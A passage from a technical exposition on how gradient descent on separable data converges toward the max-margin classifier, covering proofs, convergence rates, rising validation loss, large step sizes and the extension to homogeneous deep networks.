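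The turning can change predictions long after the classifier has learned both training examples. A new input at (1, −1.7) has a score of −0.48 at t = 100 and +0.20 at t = 10⁴, so its predicted label switches. The theorem concerns only the training set, so it does not establish whether the new label is correct. Any conclusion about test error needs a measurement or a further argument, such as the margin bounds described earlier.

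### Why the support vectors determine the limit

Soudry and colleagues give an informal argument before the full proof. It starts from the result in the first section that every score goes to infinity. That result took for granted that gradient descent drives the gradient to zero. The reason is that each step lowers the training loss by at least

η (1 − ηβσ²/2) ||∇L||².

The step-size condition makes the bracket positive. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, these reductions must have a finite sum, so the gradient must shrink to zero. This holds even if the loss is not convex.

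Suppose the direction of w converges. For the exponential loss, each example enters the negative gradient with the coefficient exp(−u), where u is its score. As w gets longer, the scores and the gaps between them grow in proportion, so the coefficients of the examples with the smallest scores become larger than the others by a factor that grows without limit.

The graph-paper example from the first section shows how fast this happens. With labels absorbed, its inputs are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3). The max-margin vector ŵ = (½, ½) gives them scores of 1, 1 and 3. Since w is roughly ŵ log t, the coefficients of the first two shrink like 1/t and that of the third like 1/t³. After a thousand steps, the third coefficient is on the order of a million times smaller than the others, so the third example hardly affects the direction.

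From some point on, then, almost every step is a sum of support vectors with positive coefficients. The steps before that point and the starting vector have a fixed total length, which becomes negligible as w grows. The limiting direction must therefore be a combination of support vectors with no negative coefficients. If we scale it so that its smallest score is 1, the resulting vector ŵ satisfies

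ŵ = Σ αₙxₙ, where αₙ ≥ 0, and αₙ = 0 unless ŵ·xₙ = 1.

Together with the requirement that ŵ·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example, these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the hard-margin problem. KKT conditions are the first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints, much as a zero slope is for an optimum without constraints. In general, a point that meets them, a KKT point, need not be the optimum. Here it is, and the proof takes one line. If v is any other vector with v·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example, then

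v·ŵ = Σ αₙ(v·xₙ) ≥ Σ αₙ = Σ αₙ(ŵ·xₙ) = ||ŵ||².

Since v·ŵ is at most ||v|| times ||ŵ||, v cannot be shorter than ŵ. So ŵ is the shortest vector that meets the constraints, and therefore the max-margin solution. In the two-point example, ŵ = 1·x₁ + ¼·x₂, and the coefficients are in the ratio of 4 to 1 found above.

The logarithm also comes from the tail of the loss. If w = g(t)ŵ, every support vector has score g, so its coefficient in the gradient is exp(−g) and g grows at a rate proportional to exp(−g). Solving for g gives log t plus a constant.

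### Closing the gap in the argument

The informal argument takes for granted that the direction of w converges, which is part of what the theorem has to establish. Soudry and colleagues get around this by starting from the expected answer and showing that w cannot stray far from it. They choose a fixed vector w̃ with exp(−w̃·xₙ) = αₙ for every support vector, and track the difference

r(t) = w(t) − ŵ log t − w̃.

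If r stays bounded, so does the remainder ρ = r + w̃, and the theorem follows. In the two-point example, w̃ is (0, log 2) and r shrinks to zero.

The proof is short for the exponential loss and gradient flow. The rate of change of ½||r||² has one part from the support vectors and one from all other examples. The support vectors contribute

(1/t) Σ αₙ (exp(−zₙ) − 1) zₙ, where zₙ = xₙ·r.

No term in this sum can be positive, because exp(−z) − 1 has the opposite sign to z. The support vectors can therefore only bring w closer to the expected path.

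The other examples can push w away from the path, but only by a limited amount. Let θ be the smallest score that ŵ gives to any example that is not a support vector. By definition θ is greater than 1, and in the graph-paper example it is 3. These examples contribute at most a constant divided by t^θ. The sum of this bound over all t from 1 to infinity is finite, so r stays bounded.

Ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss introduces two more errors. One comes from the finite steps, and its total is finite because the squared gradients have a finite sum. The other comes from the difference between the logistic slope and exp(−u), which shrinks fast enough that its total is also finite. The theorem therefore needs the loss to have an exponential shape only in its tail. The exponential loss penalises large mistakes far more heavily than the logistic loss, but both lead to the same direction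 on separable data.

### A second proof, through the logarithm of the loss

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, proved convergence to the same limit using a different method, adapted from the analysis of AdaBoost. They studied the logarithm of the loss. The main idea is easiest to see for the exponential loss and gradient flow from w = 0.

Let γ be the largest normalised margin that the data allow, and take the dot product of the negative gradient with the max-margin direction, scaled to length 1. Each example contributes exp(−u) times at least γ, so the product is at least γL. The gradient must be at least that long:

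||∇L|| ≥ γL.

Under gradient flow, −log L rises at the rate ||∇L||²/L, which by this inequality is at least γ||∇L||. The length of w grows at a rate of at most ||∇L||. So −log L always rises at least γ times as fast as ||w||. The loss starts at n, the number of examples, which gives

−log L ≥ γ||w|| − log n.

The loss is also at least exp(−u) for the example with the lowest score, so that score is at least −log L. Dividing by ||w|| then gives

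normalised margin ≥ γ − (log n)/||w||.

As w grows without bound, the margin approaches γ. Only one direction has that margin, so the direction of w must converge to it. In the two-point example, the formula guarantees a margin of at least 0.768 at t = 100, and the actual margin is 0.839.

Ji and Telgarsky carried out the argument for finite steps and the logistic loss, where it becomes much longer. Soudry and colleagues' method describes the path more precisely and gives a better bound on the speed, but the argument through the logarithm needs no special treatment for the exceptional datasets that "almost all" leaves out.

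### Exceptional datasets

In the exceptional datasets, an example lies exactly at the margin but has the coefficient αₙ = 0. The original proof fails for these datasets because no w̃ can make exp(−w̃·xₙ) equal to zero.

Take x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (1, 1). The max-margin vector is ŵ = (1, 0), which puts both examples on the margin with a score of 1. But ŵ equals x₁, so the coefficient of x₂ is zero and removing x₂ would not change the solution. Moving x₂ slightly in almost any direction either takes it off the margin, as at (1.01, 1), or makes its coefficient positive, as at (0.99, 1).

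In this example the first weight grows roughly like log t. Only x₂ contributes to the growth of the second weight, at a rate of exp(−w₁ − w₂), or approximately exp(−w₂)/t, so the second weight is about log log t. This grows without limit, so ρ is unbounded, but it is only about 2.9 when t is 10⁸ and log t is 18.4. The direction still converges to (1, 0), though more slowly than usual.

The journal version generalises this calculation. Soudry and colleagues take the support vectors with zero coefficients, remove the components that lie in the span of the other support vectors, and solve a new hard-margin problem for what is left. The solution, multiplied by log log t, is the next term in w(t). If the new problem also has support vectors with zero coefficients, they repeat the procedure to get a term in log log log t, and continue in this way until no such vectors remain.

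### Losses with heavier tails

The exponential tail is essential to the result. Suppose we replace the exponential loss in the two-point example with 1/(1 + u). This loss also decreases to zero without reaching it, and gradient flow from zero still gives both examples ever larger scores. The weights are now

w₁ = (1 + 3t)^⅓ − 1 and w₂ = ½((1 + 12t)^⅓ − 1).

Their ratio tends to 0.794 instead of ½, so the direction converges to 38.4° rather than 26.6°, with a normalised margin of 0.783 rather than 0.894.

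The reason is the relative size of the coefficients. If one example has the score u and another has 2u, the exponential loss gives the first a coefficient exp(u) times as large, which grows without limit. With the loss 1/(1 + u), the factor never exceeds 4, so examples far from the boundary continue to influence the direction however long training lasts. The limit is closer to the max-margin direction if the slope of the loss falls like a higher power of 1/u. With 1/u¹⁰ instead of 1/u², the limiting angle in the example is 29.6°.

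Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that the result does not require an exponential tail, as long as the tail falls faster than every power of u. This covers losses whose slope shrinks like exp(−u^ν) for any positive ν, and some that shrink more slowly, but not losses with polynomial tails. Their general theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero and that both w and the gradient converge in direction. They could drop the assumption about directions for slopes of the form exp(−u^ν) with ν above ¼.

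A polynomial tail can reduce the margin far more than it does in the two-point example. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) considers losses whose slope shrinks like 1/u^b. It constructs datasets of n examples on which the largest possible margin does not depend on n, but the margin of the limiting direction shrinks like n^(−1/(b+1)). For b = 2 and a million examples, this margin is on the order of 0.01.

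The same work connects gradient descent to the earlier results on penalties. For each length B, one vector has the lowest training loss among all vectors no longer than B. As B grows, these vectors trace a path that does not depend on any training algorithm. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* proves that if either this path or gradient descent converges in direction, the other converges to the same direction. This explains why Rosset and colleagues' result about vanishing penalties and Soudry and colleagues' theorem have the same limiting direction, which is determined by the tail of the loss.

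Some losses, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − u), reach zero at a finite score. Support vector machines use the hinge loss with a weight penalty. Nacson and colleagues point out that without a penalty, gradient descent typically stops at a finite w that depends on where it started. In the two-point example, gradient flow from (3, 0) stops at (3, ½), because the first point already has a score above 1. The normalised margin there is only 0.329, and further training does not change it.

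### The starting point and the step size

The squared loss, which is (1 − u)² once the labels are absorbed, also has solutions at finite w. When there are several, gradient descent converges to the one nearest its starting point. If it starts from zero, this is the shortest solution, as in the linear regression described earlier.

Adding a third entry, equal to zero, to both inputs in the two-point example shows how the squared and exponential losses differ. The third weight then has no effect on the training scores, so gradient descent never changes it. If that weight starts at 5, the squared loss leads to (1, ½, 5), and the 5 still affects the score of every new input whose third entry is not zero. The exponential loss also leaves the weight at 5, but the other two grow without limit, so its share of the direction shrinks to zero. The limiting direction is the same for every start. After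 a finite time, the direction may still depend on the start, since the vector formed by the other two weights has a length of only 20.9 at t = 10⁸.

The step size also has no effect on the limit, provided that training converges. For the logistic loss on the two-point data, the theorem allows any fixed step below 2. The exponential loss has no fixed β, because its slope changes ever faster as u becomes more negative. Soudry and colleagues show that a step below 1/L(w(0)) is enough for this loss. In the two-point example, that bound is ½ if w starts from zero.

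*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (2023) later proved that, with the logistic loss and linearly separable data, any constant step size leads to the max-margin direction. The original theorem's proof requires small steps, but its result holds without them, at least for this loss. With a large step, the training loss can go up and down at first, but it eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. The paper also includes an experiment on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8.

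### The intercept

The theorem applies to decision boundaries that pass through the origin. Appending an entry of 1 to every input removes this restriction, as the first section noted, and the weight b of that entry is called the intercept. The theorem still holds for the extended inputs, but there the length of the weight vector includes b. Gradient descent therefore converges to the solution of

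minimise ||w||² + b² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where x and y are again the original inputs and labels. A standard support vector machine minimises ||w||² alone, and the two can have different boundaries.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with a negative example at −1 and a positive one at 5. The support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between them, at 2, with w = ⅓ and b = −⅔. Gradient descent converges in direction to w = ½ and b = −½, which puts the boundary at 1. This vector is shorter when its length includes b as well as w, because the smaller intercept more than offsets the larger w. Only the negative example is a support vector in the gradient descent solution.

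The boundary at 1 still maximises the margin in the extended space, but it is no longer as far as possible from the examples in the original space. Anyone who compares a trained logistic regression with a standard support vector machine has to allow for this. Appending a constant larger than 1 reduces the difference, because the same intercept then requires a smaller weight.

### Several classes

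Classifiers with K classes usually have one weight vector for each class and output the class with the highest score. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for an example x with the correct class y is

log(1 + Σ exp(−(w_y·x − w_k·x))),

where the sum runs over the K − 1 wrong classes k. Each term depends on the lead of the correct class over one wrong class. An example with ten possible classes therefore acts much like nine examples with two classes, and the lead takes the place of u.

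Soudry and colleagues use this correspondence to extend their theorem. For almost all separable datasets, any starting point and a small enough step, the weight vector of each class behaves as

w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t + ρ_k(t),

with a bounded remainder. The vectors ŵ_k together solve the multiclass version of the hard-margin problem:

minimise Σ ||w_k||² subject to w_y·x ≥ w_k·x + 1 for every training example and every wrong class k.

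With two classes, the solution is ½ŵ for one class and −½ŵ for the other, so the difference between the two vectors is the ŵ of the original theorem. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the problem has 450,000 constraints.

"Separable" here means only that some set of weight vectors gives every example's correct class the highest score. It does not require a hyperplane between each class and all the others. For example, if three classes lie on a line, with examples at −1, 0 and 1, no single threshold separates the middle class from the other two, but the scores −2x − 1, 0 and 2x − 1 classify all three examples correctly. The theorem can therefore apply to data that a set of two-class linear classifiers, one for each class, could not fit.

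### Data that no hyperplane separates

The original theorem covers only datasets that a linear classifier can label without error. Ji and Telgarsky showed that gradient descent also follows a predictable path on datasets where this is impossible. They divide the examples into two groups. An example belongs to the separable group if some weight vector gives it a positive score without giving any other example a negative one. The rest form the conflicting group, in which any vector that classifies one example correctly must misclassify another.

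Within the space spanned by the conflicting examples, their total loss has a unique minimum at some finite vector v̄. Perpendicular to that space, the separable group has its own max-margin direction ū. Starting from zero, gradient descent approaches the ray

v̄ + rū, with r growing without limit.

The part of w in the span of the conflicting examples converges to a finite vector v̄, as in ordinary logistic regression on noisy data, while the rest of w grows like log t in the direction ū. If all the data are separable, v̄ is zero and the ray is the one in the original theorem. If the conflicting examples span the whole space, all of w converges to v̄.

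A small example has four inputs, again with labels absorbed: (1, 0), (0, 1), a second copy of (0, 1), and (0, −1). The last three conflict because they represent the same input, labelled positive twice and negative once. With the logistic loss, the second weight settles at log 2, which gives the positive label a predicted probability of two thirds, equal to its share among the three. With the exponential loss, it settles at half that value, so the choice of loss affects the result on conflicting data, though not on separable data. The first weight grows like log t under both losses, and the direction of w converges to (1, 0), although one of the four examples stays misclassified throughout.

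## How slowly the margin grows, and why test loss can rise meanwhile

The formula w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t) also shows how fast gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution. The training loss falls quickly but the margin grows very slowly, so a classifier with negligible training loss can still be some distance from the max-margin solution. The formula also explains why the loss on new data often rises during this time, even if the classifier makes fewer mistakes on that data.

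### Two rates from one formula

For almost all datasets, ρ(t) is bounded, so the score of a support vector after t steps is log t plus a bounded amount. Its loss is roughly a constant times 1/t. The losses on all other examples shrink faster, so the total training loss also falls like 1/t.

The normalised margin has the form

(log t + a) / (||ŵ|| log t + b),

where a and b stay bounded. This ratio approaches 1/||ŵ||, the largest possible margin, and the gap between the two shrinks only like 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues proved that both rates hold for every linearly separable dataset, including the exceptional ones, and gave an example on which neither can be improved.

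Because log(t²) is 2 log t, halving the margin gap requires squaring the number of steps. In the two-point example from the previous section, the gap is 0.056 at t = 100, 0.028 at t = 10⁴ and 0.014 at t = 10⁸. The next halving takes until t = 10¹⁶, which a computer performing a million steps per second would need about 300 years to reach. Each halving also roughly squares the training loss, which is about 10⁻⁸ when the gap is 0.014 and about 10⁻¹⁶ when it is 0.007.

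### Two test points

Suppose we test the classifier from that example on two new points, (1, −1.6) and (1, −2.2), again with the labels absorbed. The max-margin vector (1, ½) gives them scores of 0.2 and −0.1, so it classifies the first correctly and the second incorrectly.

Early in training, w points too far upwards, so both scores are negative. The score of (1, −1.6) becomes positive only at t ≈ 250, when the training loss is already near 0.005. The score of (1, −2.2) stays negative throughout. The table gives the logistic loss on each point.

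| Time t | Loss on (1, −1.6) | Loss on (1, −2.2) | Summed test loss | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 2.11 | 2.90 | 2 |
| 10⁴ | 0.39 | 2.53 | 2.92 | 1 |
| 10⁸ | 0.07 | 3.40 | 3.47 | 1 |

The number of errors falls from two to one, but the summed loss is higher at each later time in the table. The loss on the first point cannot fall below zero, while the loss on the second grows without limit because its score is about −0.1 log t − 1.5 for large t. If we convert the scores to probabilities, the classifier gives the second point's wrong label a probability of 88% at t = 100 and 97% at t = 10⁸.

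Loss can also rise on a validation set, the labelled examples that engineers keep out of training and use to monitor it. Soudry and colleagues proved that if the max-margin solution mislabels even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least in proportion to log t. The score of that example is a negative number times log t, plus smaller terms, and the logistic loss of a very negative score nearly equals the score's absolute value. The other examples cannot offset this growth, because their losses cannot be negative. In practice, almost every classifier mislabels some validation examples, so validation loss normally rises when training runs for a long time on separable data.

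Soudry and colleagues therefore advised engineers to decide when to stop by the validation error, rather than by the validation loss or whether the training loss has flattened. This is good advice if only the labels matter, but the growing overconfidence is a defect for users who rely on the predicted probabilities. Scaling w down after training can reduce the overconfidence without changing any predicted label.

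### The CIFAR-10 run of 2018

Soudry and colleagues showed the same pattern in a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, trained on CIFAR-10 with the cross-entropy loss and no regularisation. They used stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

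| Epoch | Training error (%) | Training loss | Validation error (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.1 | 12.4 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 10.4 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 11.1 | 0.77 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 9.1 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.0001 | 8.92 | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.00003 | 8.9 | 1.18 |

The validation loss more than doubled over the run while the validation error fell. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have meant choosing epoch 50, which has the highest validation error in the table.

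But the late gain is very small. Training ten times longer, from epoch 400 to epoch 4,000, lowered the validation error by 0.2 percentage points. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, with the training error at zero, it fell by 0.02 points, or two images in 10,000. It had risen by 0.7 points between epochs 100 and 200, so the fluctuations in this run were larger than the late gain. Soudry and colleagues also report the final validation error as 8.9% in their table but 8.3% in the plot's caption, a difference also larger than the late gain.

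The run is good evidence that validation loss and validation error can move in opposite directions for thousands of epochs, but weak evidence that training past zero error improves a network. The theorem for linear classifiers does not cover this kind of network.

### A guarantee for every stopping time

The slow rate is a problem for anyone who stops training after a realistic number of steps. The 1/log t rate alone guarantees that w gives every training example a positive score only once the direction of w is within about γ of the max-margin direction, where γ is the largest normalised margin. That takes on the order of exp(1/γ) steps, which is about 500 million for γ = 0.05. The rate does not rule out overfitting before then.

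Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, closed this gap under a strong assumption. All inputs have length at most 1, and a single direction separates not only the training set but everything the data source can produce, with a normalised margin of at least γ. Suppose we draw n training examples and run gradient flow on the average exponential loss from w = 0. Then with high probability, at every time T,

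test error ≤ c · ( 1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n) ),

where c stands for constants and logarithmic factors. Shamir proved similar results for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent.

The proof requires only a fairly wide margin on most of the training examples, which gradient flow reaches long before it gets close to the max-margin solution. The inequality ||∇L|| ≥ γL from the previous section implies that the average loss L is at most 1/(γ²T). The length of w is also bounded, because gradient flow on a convex loss never moves w away from a vector whose loss is no higher than w's. The vector of length log(1/L)/γ in the max-margin direction has a loss no higher than L, so w, which started at zero, can be at most twice as long.

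Since the average loss is L, at most a share p of the examples can have a loss of L/p or more. All others have scores above log(p/L). Dividing by the length of w shows that their distance from the decision boundary is more than

(γ/2) · ( 1 − log(1/p) / log(1/L) ).

For γ = 0.1 and T = 10⁶, L is at most 10⁻⁴. For p = 1%, this means that at least 99% of the training examples are more than 0.025 from the boundary. The bound on test error then follows from a standard margin bound that allows for a few exceptions.

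The first term of Shamir's bound falls as training continues, while the second depends only on the data. Once T exceeds n, more training hardly lowers the bound. Up to logarithmic factors, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error better than 1/(γ²n) in this setting. The test error can still rise or fall while staying below the bound, so "never overfit" in Shamir's title means that the test error never gets much worse than this guarantee.

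The guarantee is also useful only when the margin is large enough. With 100,000 training examples, the second term, before multiplication by c, is 0.001 for γ = 0.1 and 0.1 for γ = 0.01. For γ = 0.003 it exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The guarantee also assumes that the data source has no wrong labels or overlapping classes. When it has either, stopping early can be better.

### Most of the turning happens early

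Under gradient flow, the direction of w turns at a speed of at most ||∇L||/||w||. Since ||∇L|| falls like 1/t and ||w|| grows like log t, the turning slows quickly. In the two-point example, the direction starts at 63.4° and has to turn by 36.8° to reach its limit. It turns 30.4° by t = 100, and only another 4.7° by t = 10⁸.

Bao analysed this early stage in August 2026, using the cosine of the angle between w and the max-margin direction. In simulations on two small datasets, the cosine levelled off long before the length of w did. Bao also proved that gradient descent reaches a rough alignment at a rate that the long-run formula does not capture: the cosine improves roughly like log log t, with upper and lower bounds that match up to constants.

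The alignment is only rough: for inputs of length at most 1, the proof covers cosines between w and its limit up to about γ, or up to √γ for favourable datasets. With γ = 0.1, these are angles of 84° and 72°, so w may still be nearly perpendicular to its limit. The guaranteed time is a double exponential with γ² in the denominator of the inner exponent, so it is enormous for narrow margins. For such data, the simulations are better evidence of early turning than the theorem. The theorem also requires a step size no larger than a small multiple of γ², and Bao leaves open what happens with larger steps.

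### Normalised and accelerated steps

With a fixed step size, the actual steps become shorter and shorter, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Changing the loss does not solve this. Nacson and colleagues found that within a broad family of losses that lead to the max-margin solution, none achieves a better rate than 1/log t with a fixed step size. They therefore divided each gradient of the exponential loss by the current loss:

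w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) ∇L(w(t)) / L(w(t)), with η(t) = 1/√(t+1).

If no input is longer than 1, the length of ∇L/L always lies between γ and 1, so the length of w now grows like √t instead of log t. The bounded offset that keeps w away from the max-margin direction therefore becomes negligible much sooner. Nacson and colleagues proved that the margin gap shrinks at least as fast as log t/√t.

Dividing the gradient by the loss in gradient flow changes the speed of w but not its path. In the two-point example, w now takes time 23.4 to reach the point it would otherwise reach at t = 10⁸.

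*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) lists two faster rates, both from 2021. Normalised gradient descent can reach a gap of order 1/t, and accelerated methods, which combine the current gradient with earlier ones, can reach log t/t². The last column of this table sets all constants to 1, so it shows only roughly how large the differences are.

| Method | Margin gap | Steps to a gap of 0.01 |
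|---|---|---|
| Fixed step size | 1/log t | about 10⁴³ |
| Normalised, Nacson and colleagues | log t/√t | about 2 million |
| Normalised, 2021 | 1/t | 100 |
| Accelerated, 2021 | log t/t² | about 17 |

Momentum alone does not have this effect. Soudry and colleagues added it to gradient descent with a fixed step size on a synthetic dataset of 16 points, and the margin gap still shrank logarithmically.

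Nacson and colleagues also tried normalised gradients on neural networks, which their theorem does not cover. With them, a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units reached a test error of 1.4% on MNIST after 3,000 steps, compared with 1.91% for ordinary gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a 28-layer network reached 6.93%, compared with 9.90%. These gains are much larger than the late gain in the 2018 run, but they don't isolate the effect of the margin. On MNIST, the training loss of ordinary gradient descent had stalled, so normalisation also helped the network fit the training set. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a weight penalty did better still on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 4.45%.

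### Steps that make the loss rise and fall

Another way to speed up training is to use a fixed step size so large that the loss no longer falls at every step. For the average logistic loss and inputs of length at most 1, any step size below 8 guarantees that the loss falls at every step. Above that, a step can overshoot, so that correcting the prediction for one example makes the prediction for another wrong. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

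Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, proved that the oscillation ends after a number of steps at most proportional to η, if η is large compared with the number of examples. Once the loss is at most 1/η, the oscillation does not return. The loss then falls like 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic factors, so a larger step size makes it fall faster in this phase. For a budget of T steps, they chose η proportional to T, which leaves at least half the steps for the stable phase and gives a final loss of about 1/T². They also constructed a dataset on which gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot reach a loss below order 1/T if the loss never rises.

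The limit on η in this result comes from the bound on the oscillating phase. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, showed that for two-dimensional data this phase does not keep getting longer as η grows. The region where the loss is low enough for stability surrounds the max-margin direction and widens with distance from the origin. To stay outside this region, w must jump from one side of it to the other, in longer jumps as it moves outwards. Each jump also moves w further along the max-margin direction, by at least a fraction γ² of the distance it has already covered. That distance therefore grows exponentially, and the oscillation soon ends. In an experiment on 256 MNIST images, larger steps did not lengthen the phase either. Crawshaw and Liu conjectured that the result holds in any dimension.

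Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disproved the conjecture in October 2026. For a fixed number of examples n and a small enough margin, the longest possible oscillating phase grows like

(log η)^k, where k = min(n, d) − 2.

With two examples or two dimensions, k is zero and the phase does not depend on η, as Crawshaw and Liu had found. In higher dimensions, an example can repeatedly lose almost all influence on the steps and later regain it. The growth is still mild for small k. With three examples in three dimensions, raising η from a thousand to a million only doubles log η.

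Also in October 2026, Gong and Li's *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* proved an upper bound with explicit constants. With η = 1/ε, gradient descent reaches a loss of ε within a constant times (log(1/ε))^p steps, where p depends on the margin and on the number of dimensions that the data span. Ignoring logarithms, earlier bounds for general data were of order 1/ε for small steps and 1/√ε for large ones. The improvement is mainly theoretical, because p can be large. For a margin of 0.1 and data that span 20 dimensions, their formula gives p = 60, and the new bound is better than 1/√ε only for losses below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

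Gradient descent can make fast progress without oscillating. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves convergence at a rate it describes as exponential, using steps that grow on a simple preset schedule and stay in the stable regime. Large steps also help when the loss includes a weight penalty. In *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) reduced the number of steps in that case from about κ to about √κ, where the condition number κ measures how unevenly the loss curves in different directions.

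These results on large steps concern the training loss, and a low loss does not guarantee a wide margin. The max-margin limit holds for any fixed step size η. But if η grows with the number of steps, the length of w can be of order η, and Wu and colleagues (2024) noted that this kept them from proving a good margin.

The two-point example shows that a large step size can stall the margin's growth. Suppose gradient descent on the logistic loss starts at w = 0 with a step size of 50, far above the original theorem's limit of 2. The first step gives w = (25, 50), which scores the two training examples 25 and 100. The training loss is now about 10⁻¹¹, but the normalised margin is 0.447, half the largest possible value. The gradient has almost vanished, so w hardly moves after that. With small steps, the test point (1, −1.6) gets the right label at t ≈ 250, but after this one large step it would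 take about 10³³ more steps.

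## Extending the result to deep networks, 2018 to 2025

The networks that engineers train past zero error usually have many layers, and the theorem for linear classifiers does not cover them. Soudry and colleagues could apply it to a deep network only when training changes a single layer of weights. When all layers change at once, the score is no longer linear in the weights and the loss is no longer convex. Between 2018 and 2025, researchers proved that gradient descent still tends to widen a margin in many of these networks. They also found that the final margin can be far below the largest possible.

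### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinearity in between. With matrices A₁ to A_L, the score is A_L⋯A₁x, which equals β·x for a single vector β. The network can therefore represent only linear classifiers, and the extra layers change the path of gradient descent but not the possible decision boundaries.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, studied gradient flow on fully connected linear networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They proved that β converges in direction to the ordinary max-margin solution if the initial loss is low enough to guarantee zero training error. Each layer's weight matrix also approaches rank one, so the layer eventually passes on a single combination of its inputs. Earlier proofs needed further assumptions,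 for example that the support vectors span the input space.

The limit can change if some connections are missing. In a two-layer diagonal network, each hidden unit receives only one input, and the score is a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ + …, so the entries of β are the products aᵢbᵢ. The smallest value of aᵢ² + bᵢ² that gives a particular βᵢ is 2|βᵢ|. Minimising the length of the weight vector therefore minimises the L1 norm of β, the norm that appeared in boosting. In a fully connected network, the corresponding minimum depends on the Euclidean length of β.

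For the single training example at (2, 1) from the section on boosting, the fully connected network converges to the direction (2, 1). If all its weights start at the same positive value, the diagonal network converges to the direction (1, 0), as coordinate descent did.

### Why ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous

Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If we multiply all the weights by a positive number c, the weighted sums in the first layer scale by c. The ReLU outputs do too, because max(0, cz) equals c·max(0, z). The second layer's weights have also been multiplied by c, so its weighted sums scale by c², and after L layers the score scales by c^L. A network with this property is called homogeneous of order L. Convolutional layers and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values,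 also preserve this property.

A bias is the intercept of a single unit. Multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies a second-layer bias by c but the rest of the sum by c², so a network with such biases is no longer homogeneous. First-layer biases don't cause this problem, because they act like weights on a constant input.

In a homogeneous network, the predicted label depends only on the direction of θ, the vector of all the weights. The normalised margin is the smallest u in the training set, divided by ||θ||^L. Since L now stands for the order, "loss" denotes the training loss in the formulas below.

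### The theorem of Lyu and Li

Lyu and Li (2019) give the main result for these networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Its simplest form concerns gradient flow on the exponential loss, summed over n training examples, under three assumptions.

1. The network is homogeneous with order L.
2. Its output changes regularly enough with the weights for the chain rule to hold. ReLU networks meet this condition despite their kinks.
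3. At some time t₀, the loss is below 1.

The third assumption guarantees zero training error. If the sum of all the terms exp(−u) is below 1, then so is each term, and every u is positive. For the logistic loss, the threshold is log 2. The theorem does not explain how training reaches the threshold, only what happens afterwards:

- The smoothed margin, log(1/loss)/||θ||^L, never falls, and it rises whenever the direction of θ changes.
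- The loss goes to zero like 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)), and the length of θ grows like (log t)^(1/L).
- Every limit point of the direction θ/||θ|| is the direction of a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½||θ||² subject to u ≥ 1 for every training example.

The smoothed margin is at most (log n)/||θ||^L below the normalised margin, and this gap vanishes as θ grows. The normalised margin can therefore fall temporarily, but it trends upwards overall. For L = 1, the rates reduce to 1/t and log t. As with linear classifiers, the shortest θ that satisfies the constraints has the largest normalised margin.

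At a KKT point, the weights satisfy

θ = Σ λₙ∇uₙ(θ), where λₙ ≥ 0, and λₙ = 0 unless uₙ = 1.

Here ∇uₙ is the gradient of example n's u with respect to the weights. In a linear classifier this gradient is xₙ, and the equation reduces to the earlier one for ŵ in terms of its support vectors.

Lyu and Li proved similar results for the logistic and cross-entropy losses, and for gradient descent with small enough finite steps. The finite-step result requires the network's output to be twice differentiable in the weights, which rules out ReLU networks.

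### Why the smoothed margin cannot fall

The proof splits the velocity of θ into two perpendicular parts. The radial part, with speed v, changes only θ's length r, and the tangential part, with speed s, changes only θ's direction. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of θ, v² + s².

Homogeneity gives a lower bound on the radial speed. Differentiating uₙ(cθ) = c^L uₙ(θ) with respect to c at c = 1 gives θ·∇uₙ = L uₙ. The velocity of θ is Σ exp(−uₙ)∇uₙ, so its dot product with θ is

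r v = L Σ exp(−uₙ) uₙ ≥ L · loss · log(1/loss).

The inequality holds because every uₙ is at least log(1/loss), as in the second proof for linear classifiers.

We can now compare the numerator and denominator of the smoothed margin. The numerator, log(1/loss), has a relative growth rate of

(v² + s²) / (loss · log(1/loss)) ≥ L(v² + s²)/(r v) = L v/r + L s²/(r v).

The denominator, r^L, grows at a relative rate of exactly L v/r. The smoothed margin therefore grows at a relative rate of at least L s²/(r v), which is never negative. Growth in the weight vector's length alone cannot lower the smoothed margin, and any change in the vector's direction raises it.

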